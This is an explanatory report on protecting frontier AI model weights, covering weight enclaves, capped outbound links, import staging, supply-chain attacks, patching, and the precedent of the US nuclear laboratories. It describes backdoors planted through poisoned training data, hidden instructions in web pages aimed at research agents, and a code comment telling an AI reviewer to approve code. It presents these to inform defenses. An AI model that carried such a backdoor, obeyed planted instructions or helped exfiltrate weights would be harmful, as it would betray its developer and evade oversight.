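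Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, warn that connecting data centers exposes their internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between two sites. One of the main open questions for Thiergart and colleagues is whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several validated encryptors in a row. The inner boundary is there partly in case no one can. If the encryptors fail, the attacker reaches the outer network and any methods and code on it, but still has to get the weights out of an enclave.

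### The weight enclaves

A weight enclave is an inner network for the machines that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train, fine-tune and run the model and those that researchers use to study its internals. Everything else, including less risky models, stays outside. Each enclave sits in a single facility, but it is an open question whether it needs its own building or only its own room or set of racks.

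An enclave has to be large enough to hold a whole cluster of accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that accelerator networks have no points where an operator could inspect traffic and enforce rules. A boundary between accelerators would therefore have no place for a guard. The enclave keeps that fast traffic inside, and the guard goes where much less data needs to pass.

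Machines in an enclave run only software on an approved list. Each program has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before anyone can install it, so malware that arrives as a separate program should not start. Malware that exploits a flaw in an approved program might still run, which is a good reason to install as little software as possible.

The standard also bans interactive coding in an enclave, so a researcher who wants to look inside the model has to write a script elsewhere, get it tested and signed, and wait for the output. This will probably hinder interpretability most, the study of how a model's weights produce its behavior, because so much of that work is trying something, looking at the result and trying again.

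Data can leave an enclave through a link whose speed is capped in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. A cap in ordinary software would be weaker, because an attacker who controlled the computer could raise it. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so code and training data can come in faster.

The cap works only if it covers every way out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 security experts, lists management networks as one route for stolen weights, alongside the main networks and covert channels. Guo and Tomlinson describe how these networks connect to a small processor on each server's motherboard, which lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely, independently of the operating system. If the management network runs to a desk outside the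 enclave, it is a second way out that the cap doesn't cover. The designer can keep the administrators' stations inside the enclave or send management traffic through the same capped link.

Shielded racks must cut radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, which should defeat most of the radio channels researchers have demonstrated.

Thiergart and colleagues also want a further boundary around each accelerator. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt it again before it reaches the server's main processor, so an attacker who took over the server could not read it. Current chips do not fully achieve this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an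 attacker might run approved operations in an order that moves data out. One possible fix is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. Such features take years to design, so a developer that wants them by 2028 needs to be talking to chipmakers already.

### Whether an enclave is air-gapped

Thiergart and colleagues describe enclaves as air-gapped subnetworks, but they also expect code to enter across the boundary and outside programs to send requests to the model. Shirey's strict definition of an air gap rules out even a slow link, so by that definition an enclave is only an isolated network with one tightly controlled exit.

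The label affects what people check. Someone who believes an enclave is air-gapped will look for USB drives and radio signals, and may never ask how many bytes a day leave over the link.

The table compares the capped link with stricter boundaries that a developer could put around an enclave.

| Boundary | What crosses without a carrier | Main opening for a thief | Cost to researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
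| Full separation | Nothing | Drives that people carry out | Every request and every result waits for a carrier |
| Data diode pointing inward | Requests, code and data | Drives that people carry out | Every result waits for a carrier |
| Data diode pointing outward | Results | The diode itself, at full speed unless it also has a cap | Every request and program waits for a carrier |
| Capped two-way link | Both, with a limit on what leaves | Slow theft of weights, fast theft of small secrets | Large outputs wait for a carrier |

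The capped link lets researchers in another city ask the model questions and get answers in seconds, which none of the other three boundaries allows. A pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions would also allow this, but that is again a two-way link. Diodes are also awkward for ordinary software, much of which waits for an acknowledgment. The software vendor VIDIZMO notes that a program that needs a reply across a one-way boundary hangs until it times out, or returns an error.

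A capped link protects small secrets much less well than large ones. At a cap of 1 million bits per second, the 2 TB model would take 185 days to leave, and a heavily compressed copy of 250 GB would take 23 days. A 200 MB adapter would take 27 minutes, and an encryption key would take well under a thousandth of a second. The thief would still have to get these small secrets off the outer network, but that network has more people and looser rules.

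A two-way link may also let an attacker with a foothold on the outer network steer malware in the enclave within seconds, search for the right files and try again after a mistake.

Full separation is not always safer, because people who cannot get results out over a link will carry them out on drives. An enclave where staff carry out fifty drives a week may well be easier to steal from than one with a capped link and no outgoing drives.

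Because the standard allows several enclaves, a developer could choose a different boundary for each. An archive of old models needs almost no contact with the outside, so it can be fully separated with little disruption. An enclave used only for training mostly takes data in, so it might need only a diode that lets data in and a closely watched drive, used rarely, to carry the finished weights out. An enclave where researchers talk to a model all day needs the capped link.

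### Training across several sites

The standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for an enclave's outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

A direct link would have to be fast to be useful, so anyone who got past its encryptors could take the weights at the same speed. A drive is slower to exploit. It leaves at a known time, carried by a person, and the standard requires two people to authorize any operation on the weights, at least one of them a top-level custodian. If the key travels separately, a thief who steals the drive in transit gets only encrypted data. But the drive is also the one approved way for a complete copy of the model to leave the building, so a spy on the staff would want to become one of the two people who authorize its use.

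A separate rule requires enclave traffic on cables, even if encrypted, to run through a protected distribution system (hardened conduit with alarms) whenever it leaves the secured rooms. That is practical between neighboring buildings. Taken literally, the rule would also cover a model's answers sent to an office in another city, and few companies could armor a cable that long. A later version will probably have to specify which traffic the rule covers.

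The ban on direct links matters most for training, because developers increasingly want to train one model at several sites. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a single data center runs into limits on space, power and cooling. Microsoft, for example, is joining data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together in near real time.

When several sites train one model, each works on different data and calculates a correction for every weight. The sites then combine their corrections and continue from the same updated weights. At 16 bits per correction, one set for the example model of 2 trillion parameters is 4 TB. Sending that in 10 seconds would require a link of 3.2 trillion bits per second. The same link could carry the 2 TB model out in 5 seconds.

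Combining updates less often would still require a link fast enough to steal the model. One exchange a day would need about 370 million bits per second. At that speed, a thief could take the full model in 12 hours, or the 250 GB copy in an hour and a half. An update has one number for each weight, so it is about as big as the model, and any cap on the link's speed that slows theft would also slow the exchange.

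Smaller updates help, but probably not enough. Sending only the weights that changed could shrink a reinforcement-learning update to about 40 GB, but a link that can carry even one such update a day could leak the 250 GB copy in about six days.

The remaining option is to send updates by courier. Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. Volume is not an obstacle, since a drive holding 4 TB fits in a pocket. But a 90-day run would have only 90 exchanges, while sites with a fast connection could exchange updates after each of many thousands of training steps. Each site would spend most of the day working without the others' latest updates. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this relatively well, because much of the work is running the model on practice tasks, which a site can do with slightly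 old weights. Ordinary training on text would probably suffer more, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule.

Running a finished model at several sites is much easier. A courier takes the weights to each enclave once per version, and the copies don't need to communicate afterward. A developer could therefore train in its largest data center and spread the other work across other sites. The largest model it could train would then depend on how much power it could bring to one place.

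Thiergart and colleagues invite evidence on whether the lines can be secured, and say it may change the requirements. Even perfect encryptors would leave some risk. Two enclaves with a fast line between them are in effect one enclave in two places, so a thief can choose the site with weaker guards or more easily bribed staff. The line would also be fast enough to make signaling through packet timing a serious concern, this time from machines that can read the weights.

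### How fast the outbound link should be

The standard does not set a figure for the cap, so a developer has to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centers can limit the speed of their gateways in both directions, but they give no figures either.

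The approach assumes that the model is much larger than the useful output that has to leave the enclave. That assumption is safe for a few hundred researchers reading answers on a screen, but less safe for the automated research that the standard is meant for. If models in an enclave sent out 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, the output would be 40 GB. A link with that capacity could leak the 250 GB copy in about six days.

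Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. A developer can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, send out summaries instead of raw results, or remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The strongest model can also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to a weaker model on the outer network.

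Each of these has a drawback. Moving more systems into the enclave puts more software next to the weights. If the reasoning is removed, any human or automated monitor that reads it has to work inside the enclave. The weaker model may carry out the plan badly.

None of this helps much with a small model, because the same link could leak 7 GB of weights in about four hours. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the developer needs other controls when a model is not much larger than its output.

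## Bringing in data, code and patches while research continues

A cap on outgoing data does not restrict what comes in, and an AI developer has to bring in a lot: training data, open-source libraries, security patches, firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device), experiment code from outside, and web pages for research agents (AI models that run experiments with little supervision). Any of these could carry an attack into the network, as the plant's suppliers probably did with Stuxnet.

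### From the staging area to the network

Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems, and to stay there until it passes automated screening. They leave many details to the developer, but a sensible procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Staff download the file to a staging machine and record its source and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
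2. They check the publisher's digital signature and scan the file for malware and for attacks aimed at AI models.
3. Where they can, they convert the file to a simpler format, such as plain text instead of PDF, to strip out hidden code.
4. Reviewers look at anything the scanners flagged or could not process, and release or reject it.
5. A separate machine signs the approved file with the developer's own key.
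6. The file crosses through a data diode that points inward. Machines inside refuse any file without the developer's signature.

A diode is safer for imports than a USB drive, which could also carry data back out. Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* describes a UK government agency that imports patches through a diode, and calls air gaps labor-intensive and prone to poor practice. Nexor sells diodes, but the criticism is plausible, since people who carry files all day will sometimes skip a check.

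The staging machines are a weak point because they open untrusted files all day. An attacker who takes over the scanner can make it approve anything. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against treating one appliance between two networks as the whole solution. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the NCSC's alternative as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves. This is a good reason to keep the signing key away from the scanner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) lists tampering with audit logs among the risks of weak controls, so the import record also belongs on a machine the scanner cannot alter.

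Human review misses any file that a detector wrongly passes, because Thiergart and colleagues' detailed rules require people to review only data that the detectors flag or cannot handle. The developer may choose to check just a sample of that data. Random checks of approved files would at least give the developer some idea of how often detectors wrongly pass files.

### Software libraries

Nobody can read all the code an AI developer uses. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading labs' codebases can include up to billions of lines. Much AI software also depends on open-source packages from PyPI, Python's public package index. Researchers on an isolated network would instead install approved packages, at fixed versions, from an internal mirror.

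A valid signature shows who released a package, but it doesn't protect users if attackers have taken over the publisher's account. In October 2026, attackers used stolen access tokens to submit and approve malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models from many companies, through its official channels (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft of credentials to a startup hook, code that runs whenever Python starts, even in a program that never uses LiteLLM. The malware could also load more code remotely. A month later, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building AI agents and pushed two versions in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

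On an isolated network, this malware could not have sent the credentials out or fetched more code. But a state that knew its target was isolated would write malware that did not need to do either.

In May 2026, a hacking group released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a toolkit for web applications. The malware compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers got credentials from internal code repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after an earlier incident, but VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit* reports that the two devices had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the package. A single staging area makes this kind of lapse less likely, because staff update one set of machines instead of every laptop.

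A developer can also wait a week or two before importing a new release, so that other users have time to notice problems. This takes little effort and probably works well against criminals who want passwords quickly, but less well against malware that stays dormant. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes packages whose hidden malware unlocks only with certain other Python packages. A scanner that ran one of these by itself might detect nothing suspicious, so staff should test packages in the combinations that researchers will use. A state could write malware that activates only in one developer's unusual setup, as Stuxnet activated only on particular configurations of industrial controllers.

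### Firmware and experiment code

Firmware needs more care than most software because a chip's other protections depend on it. In a weight enclave, accelerators must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker controls the server. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, partly to confirm that they reject unsigned code.

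These checks fail if the attacker has stolen the manufacturer's signing key or has a helper at the manufacturer. Old firmware with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so a chip should block any return to it. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by first installing new firmware on a few test machines and comparing its copy with the one other customers received. According to an article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, Google found in May 2026 that state-linked groups were using AI models to search firmware for flaws exploitable without logging in.

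Researchers and AI models will write most experiment code inside the outer network, where it never passes through the staging area. The main check on this code is therefore the review before it enters an enclave. AI models write code much faster than people can read it, so a developer will be tempted to have another model do the review. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design inputs to compromise AI reviewers. An attacker might, for example, add a comment to the code telling the reviewing model to approve it. It would be prudent to have a person read at least the changes that affect access to the weights or the enclave's outgoing link.

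### Patches that arrive late

An isolated network tends to get its patches late. Staff have to notice that a patch exists, take it through the staging area, test it on spare machines, and find a time to restart systems that may be in the middle of a training run.

Ordinary companies are slow to patch even without these extra steps. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, which covers an annual survey of security breaches, reports a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. The organizations in the survey had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited. No comparable figure for air-gapped networks appears to be public.

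Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's measurements of the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. In 2018, the first attack came 63 days after the patch. In 2024 it came 1 day before the patch, and in 2025 an estimated 7 days before, so even installing patches instantly would have been too late for the first victims.

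AI is likely to make this worse. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually dangerous because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic also found that, even with minimal information about a flaw, the model could often use it to run code of its choice, which earlier models rarely managed.

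This ability matters a lot when patches are installed late, because attackers can compare a published patch with the old code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Developing exploits used to require scarce experts, which gave slow organizations some time to patch.

The evidence is weaker that Mythos Preview is much better at finding new flaws. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may largely reflect the extra spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that if these abilities became widely available, organizations would have to patch much faster to avoid many more successful attacks. It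 considers Mythos 5, released in June, modestly better than Mythos Preview.

A top-priority state operation could presumably write such exploits before Mythos. AI mainly reduces the work of preparing an exploit for every flaw patched since the network's last update and packing them all into a single piece of malware. That suits an attacker who expects to have little or no contact with the malware once it is inside.

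Isolation delays an attacker somewhat, because they first have to get something through the import procedure or recruit an insider. But the research agents inside may be excellent at writing exploits. Someone who manipulated one of them, through poisoned data or hidden instructions, could use it to attack the out-of-date software on the network.

US defense and intelligence officials describe the same pressures in Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’* (2026). Colin Hankey of the State Department said that staff no longer have time to work out exactly what each patch will do, so they accept more risk than before. The Defense Intelligence Agency found a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product and waited several weeks for a patch, which did not work. Early in the war in Ukraine, the original idea at US Strategic Command was to stop patching,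 but that proved untenable, and the command instead set up a team to review every interruption.

A developer probably cannot patch everything quickly, so it has to choose what to patch first. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC advises updating by default and patching at once when attackers are exploiting a critical flaw, especially on internet-facing systems. An isolated network has no such systems, but the nearest equivalents are the scanners in the staging area, the encryptors on lines between sites and the equipment on the enclave boundary. Patches for these should go in within days, even though that leaves less time to discover that an update is malicious. Patches for machines deep inside the network can more safely wait for a monthly batch.

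Frontier developers have an advantage over other organizations with isolated networks because they can run their own best models inside. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Anthropic's program that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (simulated attacks) in under three weeks. A developer could use its models to find flaws in its software before the supplier does and to draft temporary fixes, which someone would still have to test.

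### Attacks carried in training data

Moving training data across the boundary is easy. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 120 TB. A diode running at 10 gigabits per second would bring that in within 27 hours.

It is much harder to know whether the data is safe. In a poisoning attack, an attacker publishes text that they expect the developer to collect and train on. Training on this text gives the model a hidden behavior, called a backdoor, that appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation. A poisoned model might write sound code in every test but add a subtle flaw whenever it works on network security. Antivirus software won't detect the attack because the text contains no malware, and each document may look ordinary.

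Thiergart and colleagues want developers to screen every type of data a model might read, including images, audio and video. But they concede that the best available defenses "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", which include states, and they list reliable detection as an open research problem.

There is too much data for people to review by hand. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 40 million tokens, so reading 30 trillion would take 750,000 person-years. Even if a detector flagged only 0.1% of the data, reviewing the flagged part would take 750 person-years.

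Thiergart and colleagues' requirements therefore do more to limit the problem than to solve it. Developers should apply stricter thresholds to training data than to less risky imports, keep samples of any attacks they find, and record which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can scan it again when detectors improve. But a later scan cannot undo the training, so a developer that finds poisoned data a year later needs to know which models were trained on it and may have to retrain them.

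Poisoned data could let an attacker sabotage research without getting conventional malware across the gap or communicating with anything inside. Stealing weights this way would be harder, because the model would also need a way to reach the weights and send them out, and the attacker would have to plan this before training. Thiergart and colleagues worry about coordinated attacks on software and training data. A tampered library could open a route that the poisoned model has learned to use.

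As long as detectors remain unreliable, a developer should probably assume that any model trained on outside data could have a backdoor. This is a strong reason not to let the model approve imports, sign code or change the limit on outgoing data. Older archived copies of websites are somewhat safer than fresh ones, because an attacker can no longer add anything to them.

### Web pages for research agents

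Research agents on an air-gapped network cannot browse the web, so the company has to copy the useful parts onto the network. Yonatan Cale, who worked as a developer on an air-gapped network for about six years, suggests starting this early. Cale's *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* (a CISO is a company's head of security) proposes logging which sites employees use, with their agreement, and finding a substitute for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia.

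Staff can convert the pages to plain text, screen them and build a search index inside the network. The copy soon goes out of date. A page can also contain instructions that are aimed at the agent reading it but look harmless to a scanner. As with training data, no detector reliably catches these.

If agents can request pages as they need them, each request carries data out of the network. A thousand requests a day at 100 bytes each come to 100 kilobytes, which is far too little for the weights but enough for thousands of encryption keys. Importing in bulk, for example every new paper in a field each night, is safer because nobody outside learns what the agents were looking for.

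### What changes for researchers

The table shows where each kind of work could run under the SL5 standard's two boundaries.

| Work | Where it runs | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, running or fine-tuning the protected model, or studying its internals | Weight enclave | Researchers submit tested, signed code and wait for results |
| Experiments that the protected model designs | Confined environments on the outer network | The model sends out code or plans, not weights |
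| Prototyping with weaker models | Outer network | Only imported tools and data are available |
| Email, live web browsing and work with outsiders | Ordinary office network | Staff use a separate computer, and results need importing |

The outer network reaches only secured rooms, so nobody can work on it from home. Staff in other offices can use it, but those offices should probably not import files themselves, because one central staging area that sends approved files to every site is easier to monitor than a dozen small ones.

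Debugging is slower, particularly in the enclaves. When a program crashes, engineers usually want a copy of the machine's memory, but in an enclave that copy could contain weights or keys, so it has to stay inside. A supplier's engineer cannot log in remotely and has to come to the site. Developers can reproduce many bugs on the outer network with a weaker model, but some appear only when thousands of accelerators run the full model together.

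Outside collaboration would become harder too. An academic partner could no longer share a live code repository with the developer, so each side would work on its own copy and exchange changes through the staging area. Anyone who needed to work with the model directly would have to travel to one of the developer's secured rooms.

### How much isolation would slow a lab

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much isolation slows AI research. The debate rests on experience and on rough reasoning.

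Testing and signing could slow research considerably. A researcher who can test an idea in ten minutes could try 48 in an eight-hour day, one after another. If testing and signing took two hours, that would fall to four. Researchers could submit several ideas at once, but they could not learn from one result before choosing the next idea.

Competition makes even a modest slowdown hard to accept. A lab that worked 20% more slowly would fall about two and a half months behind an equal rival each year. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies underinvest in security partly because a company that spends heavily on it when its competitors don't falls behind them. Companies also bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, so a slowdown may not be worthwhile for them even when it is for the country.

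A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that isolation will become more costly as AI tools improve, because a developer would have to negotiate with the maker of each outside tool to run it inside the network, and supply the computers for it. The commenter said AI labs might be an exception because they can use their own models, but doubted that these could replace every outside tool.

Cale agreed that isolation would reduce productivity, but thought it was worth it. In Cale's experience, working on an air-gapped network is annoying but doable, and a company can do a lot to make it more comfortable. Others had objected that protecting research secrets is pointless because employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Cale replied that people in the Israeli military kept the secrets on their air-gapped network because they understood why secrecy mattered, and that lab employees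 could do the same.

This is useful evidence that skilled developers can work this way for years, but it does not show how much slower they were. A military also does not compete for staff or customers as an AI company does, and its employees cannot easily leave for a rival with better tools. Frontier research probably depends more on fresh outside data and software than most military programming does, so working this way could slow it considerably more.

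Cale's argument for starting early is stronger. If working from home causes trouble now, a company can keep allowing it while it tries a secure office closer to employees' homes. If the company waits until the threat is urgent, its overworked security staff will simply ban it. Cale suggests laying spare network cables before anyone needs them, and letting engineers try a rough version of a secure tool for accessing weights, complain about it, and return to their old methods while the security team improves the tool.

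Nevo similarly recommends building the tools for SL5 without deploying all of them immediately, and proposes small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them from scratch. Trials like these could also supply the missing measurement. A lab could have one team work in isolation for three months, then compare how many experiments it and a similar team on the normal network finished.

Another commenter objected that a focus on protecting research secrets could give companies an excuse to be less open. Cale answered that a lab could keep details of its methods private and still publish whatever the public needs to know. The commenter accepted this as an ideal but doubted that such a nuanced message would survive in practice.

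## Classified supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Three US government laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons already do large-scale computing on isolated networks: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so scientists use supercomputers to simulate how aging warheads would behave. Much of this work is secret, but the hardware comes from commercial suppliers, and the same laboratories do a lot of open science. The laboratories are probably the closest working precedent for an AI developer that wants to isolate its weights.

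### Open and classified networks

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps its classified machines in a Secure Computing Facility, separate from its unclassified Collaboration Zone and Restricted Zone. According to the laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*, people can reach most of the Collaboration Zone from the public internet, but need the laboratory's private network or an equivalent to reach the Restricted Zone. Even between these two zones, the laboratory does not allow connections from a machine in the Collaboration Zone to one in the Restricted Zone, according to its *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*.

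Los Alamos National Laboratory names some of its networks by color. According to a laboratory presentation, the yellow network holds ordinary unclassified work behind a firewall, and the turquoise network is for collaboration with outsiders, who can log in over the internet through a proxy. Another network is "physically disconnected from any other network".

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Connecting LANL HPC Platforms* describes how users copy files between classified machines at Livermore and Los Alamos over a network called SecureNet. The two sites are more than 1,000 kilometers apart, so the laboratories use the kind of long-distance line that Thiergart and colleagues are unsure anyone can secure against a state. The laboratories can buy NSA-certified encryptors, which private companies normally cannot. The government's willingness to send weapons data over such a line is some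 evidence that the line is safe, but the public would probably not know if another state had breached it.

### How files cross at Livermore

Livermore publishes its manual for moving files between the open and classified sides. The rules are much stricter for files going out.

| Route | Method | Usual time | Capacity | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In, by link | One-way electronic link | 10–15 minutes | 1 TB | Approval of the user's account |
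| In, by tape | An operator carries a tape | Up to about 4 hours | 3 TB | Approval of the user's account |
| Out, by tape | An operator carries a tape | 1–2 hours after review | 3 TB | Two people review every file |

To bring a file in, a scientist copies it to a folder on a transfer server. The server checks the folder every few minutes and sends new files over the one-way link, which serves the same purpose as an inward-pointing data diode. The server refuses direct connections from outside the laboratory, even over a VPN, so a scientist working elsewhere has to connect through a computer on site.

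The checks on incoming files look fairly light. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells users they are responsible for guarding against viruses, worms and similar hazards. The laboratory may also scan files automatically, but the published procedure describes nothing like the staging area in the SL5 standard. A state that had infected a scientist's unclassified workstation could perhaps get malware onto the classified network within 15 minutes.

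The malware would have much more trouble sending anything back. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Bulletin 489* confirms that no electronic link runs from the secure side to the open side. Most users cannot send files out. Those who can must say what kinds of file they need to move, get approval from a division or department head, and renew it every year.

Each outgoing file then goes to a derivative classifier, an employee with the authority to judge whether material is secret. The classifier moves the file to an area where its author cannot change it, and reads it. A second classifier has to confirm the decision. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's reviewer guide, classifiers should reject any binary file, which rules out model weights in their normal form. Images and films go through a separate process.

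Someone could encode the weights as text. Base64, a standard encoding, makes a file a third larger, so the 2 TB model would become about 2.7 TB and still fit within the tape system's capacity. But the reviewers would see pages of seemingly random characters. The protection depends on people reading the files, which works because few files leave.

An AI developer could not review the output of automated research this way. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. If models sent out 10 billion tokens a day, it would take 62,500 people to read everything once and 125,000 to read it twice.

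### Losses at Los Alamos

The best-known losses at Los Alamos involved people who already had access. In 1993 and 1994, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapons design division, copied simulation codes and weapons data from the classified part of the laboratory's network to the unclassified part, and then to portable tapes. Prosecutors put the total at about 800 megabytes. The network relied on users to label files honestly when they moved them.

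Investigators learned of the copying only in 1999. They never found several of the tapes, which Lee said had gone into the trash. Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts in 2000, and the government dropped the rest. No public evidence shows that another country received the tapes. The 2 TB model is about 2,500 times the size of everything Lee copied, but a developer's source code and training methods could easily be smaller than what he copied.

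In July 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing, and its director stopped almost all work at the laboratory, some of it for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory. The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and the agency that oversees it estimated $370 million. Both gave their figures to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An AI developer that moves weights on encrypted drives will also need an inventory, and mistakes in it could be almost as disruptive as a theft.

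Two years later, police searching a home in Los Alamos found classified documents on paper and on USB drives. They belonged to a contractor's employee who had been scanning old records at the laboratory. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the laboratory had left computer ports open and equipment racks unlocked, and that some system administrators could override security controls and in effect supervise themselves. The Lee case had become public seven years earlier, and the laboratory had recently lost months of work over removable disks.

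None of these people had to break through the separation between networks from outside, and the 2006 case did not require a network. These are only the cases that someone noticed.

### El Capitan's move to the classified side

New supercomputers often start on an open network so that engineers can fix problems before secrecy makes this harder. R&D World reports that researchers and IBM engineers debugged and tuned Sequoia, a Livermore machine from 2012, during early unclassified work before it moved to classified work.

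Livermore did the same with El Capitan, which cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) reports that it performs 1.742 quintillion calculations per second. Its hardware arrived in the spring of 2024. According to LeGendre and Bertsch's *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (2025), system administrators got access in June, and the first users then worked on the machine through the Collaboration Zone. The laboratory formally accepted it in October, after a series of benchmarks. Before it could move, at least three unclassified simulation programs had to run on it, and one used 4,096 nodes (separate computers that work together) at once.

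The move began on March 17, 2025. A few days earlier, *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) warned users that no data on the file system would survive. A small group of early users would then check that the machine still worked, while the laboratories adapted their codes to it. Regular production was due in September, about 15 months after the administrators first logged in.

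An AI developer could test a new cluster in the same way, using an open model or an old one, and connect it to the isolated network only once it ran reliably. Suppliers' engineers could do the hardest debugging during this testing, without access to the protected weights.

This creates a security risk. El Capitan spent about nine months on a network reachable from the internet, and malware hidden in firmware can survive erasing the disks. A developer that copied the approach would need to reinstall and check the firmware before the move. The delay would also be expensive. Los Alamos supercomputers now last three to five years, so six months between the move and full production is 10–17% of a machine's life, although early users do some useful work in that time.

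### Working on both sides

After El Capitan moved to the classified side, researchers still had Tuolumne, a smaller sibling that stayed on the unclassified side. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* reports that Tuolumne was planned to have 10–15% of El Capitan's performance. Sandia's older Red Storm instead had connections to two separate networks, one classified and one unclassified. According to *Red Storm Infrastructure*, most services on the unclassified network also existed on the classified one.

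Livermore likewise copies many of its tools across zones so they look the same in each. A scientist can write and test a program on Tuolumne in the morning, send it through the one-way link, and run it on El Capitan with secret weapons data that afternoon. The results normally stay on the classified side, where the scientist studies them.

The arrangement is less convenient for bugs that appear only at large scale. In March 2025, an ordinary job on Tuolumne could use at most 256 nodes for 12 hours, unless the user arranged for a larger one. If a program fails only on thousands of nodes, someone has to investigate on the classified machine, and even the error log can't be taken out without two reviewers.

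Most of the computers at these laboratories are probably unclassified. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007) lists about 29,000 machines on Sandia's unclassified networks (open and restricted), 3,800 on its classified network, and 1,100 classified machines with no network connection, so about 14% of the total were classified. The figures are old and do not show how staff divided their time between the networks, but they suggest that a laboratory can keep most of its office work outside the classified network.

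Sandia's classified network was available 99.96% of the time, the same as the restricted one, so isolation did not make it unreliable. People who work all day on an isolated network need ordinary office tools there. Sandia News' *Information & Security Engineering* describes a shared classified cloud, with email and collaboration software, that Sandia is building for the whole weapons complex.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

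Los Alamos National Laboratory has also put a commercial AI model on a classified supercomputer. In January 2025, it agreed with OpenAI to install the company's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, on a machine called Venado. The plan was to move Venado to a classified network and share it among the three weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says that Microsoft would help with the installation.

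According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed guards. A few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so the briefcases were presumably for security. Under the SL5 standard, developers would move weights between enclaves in much the same way.

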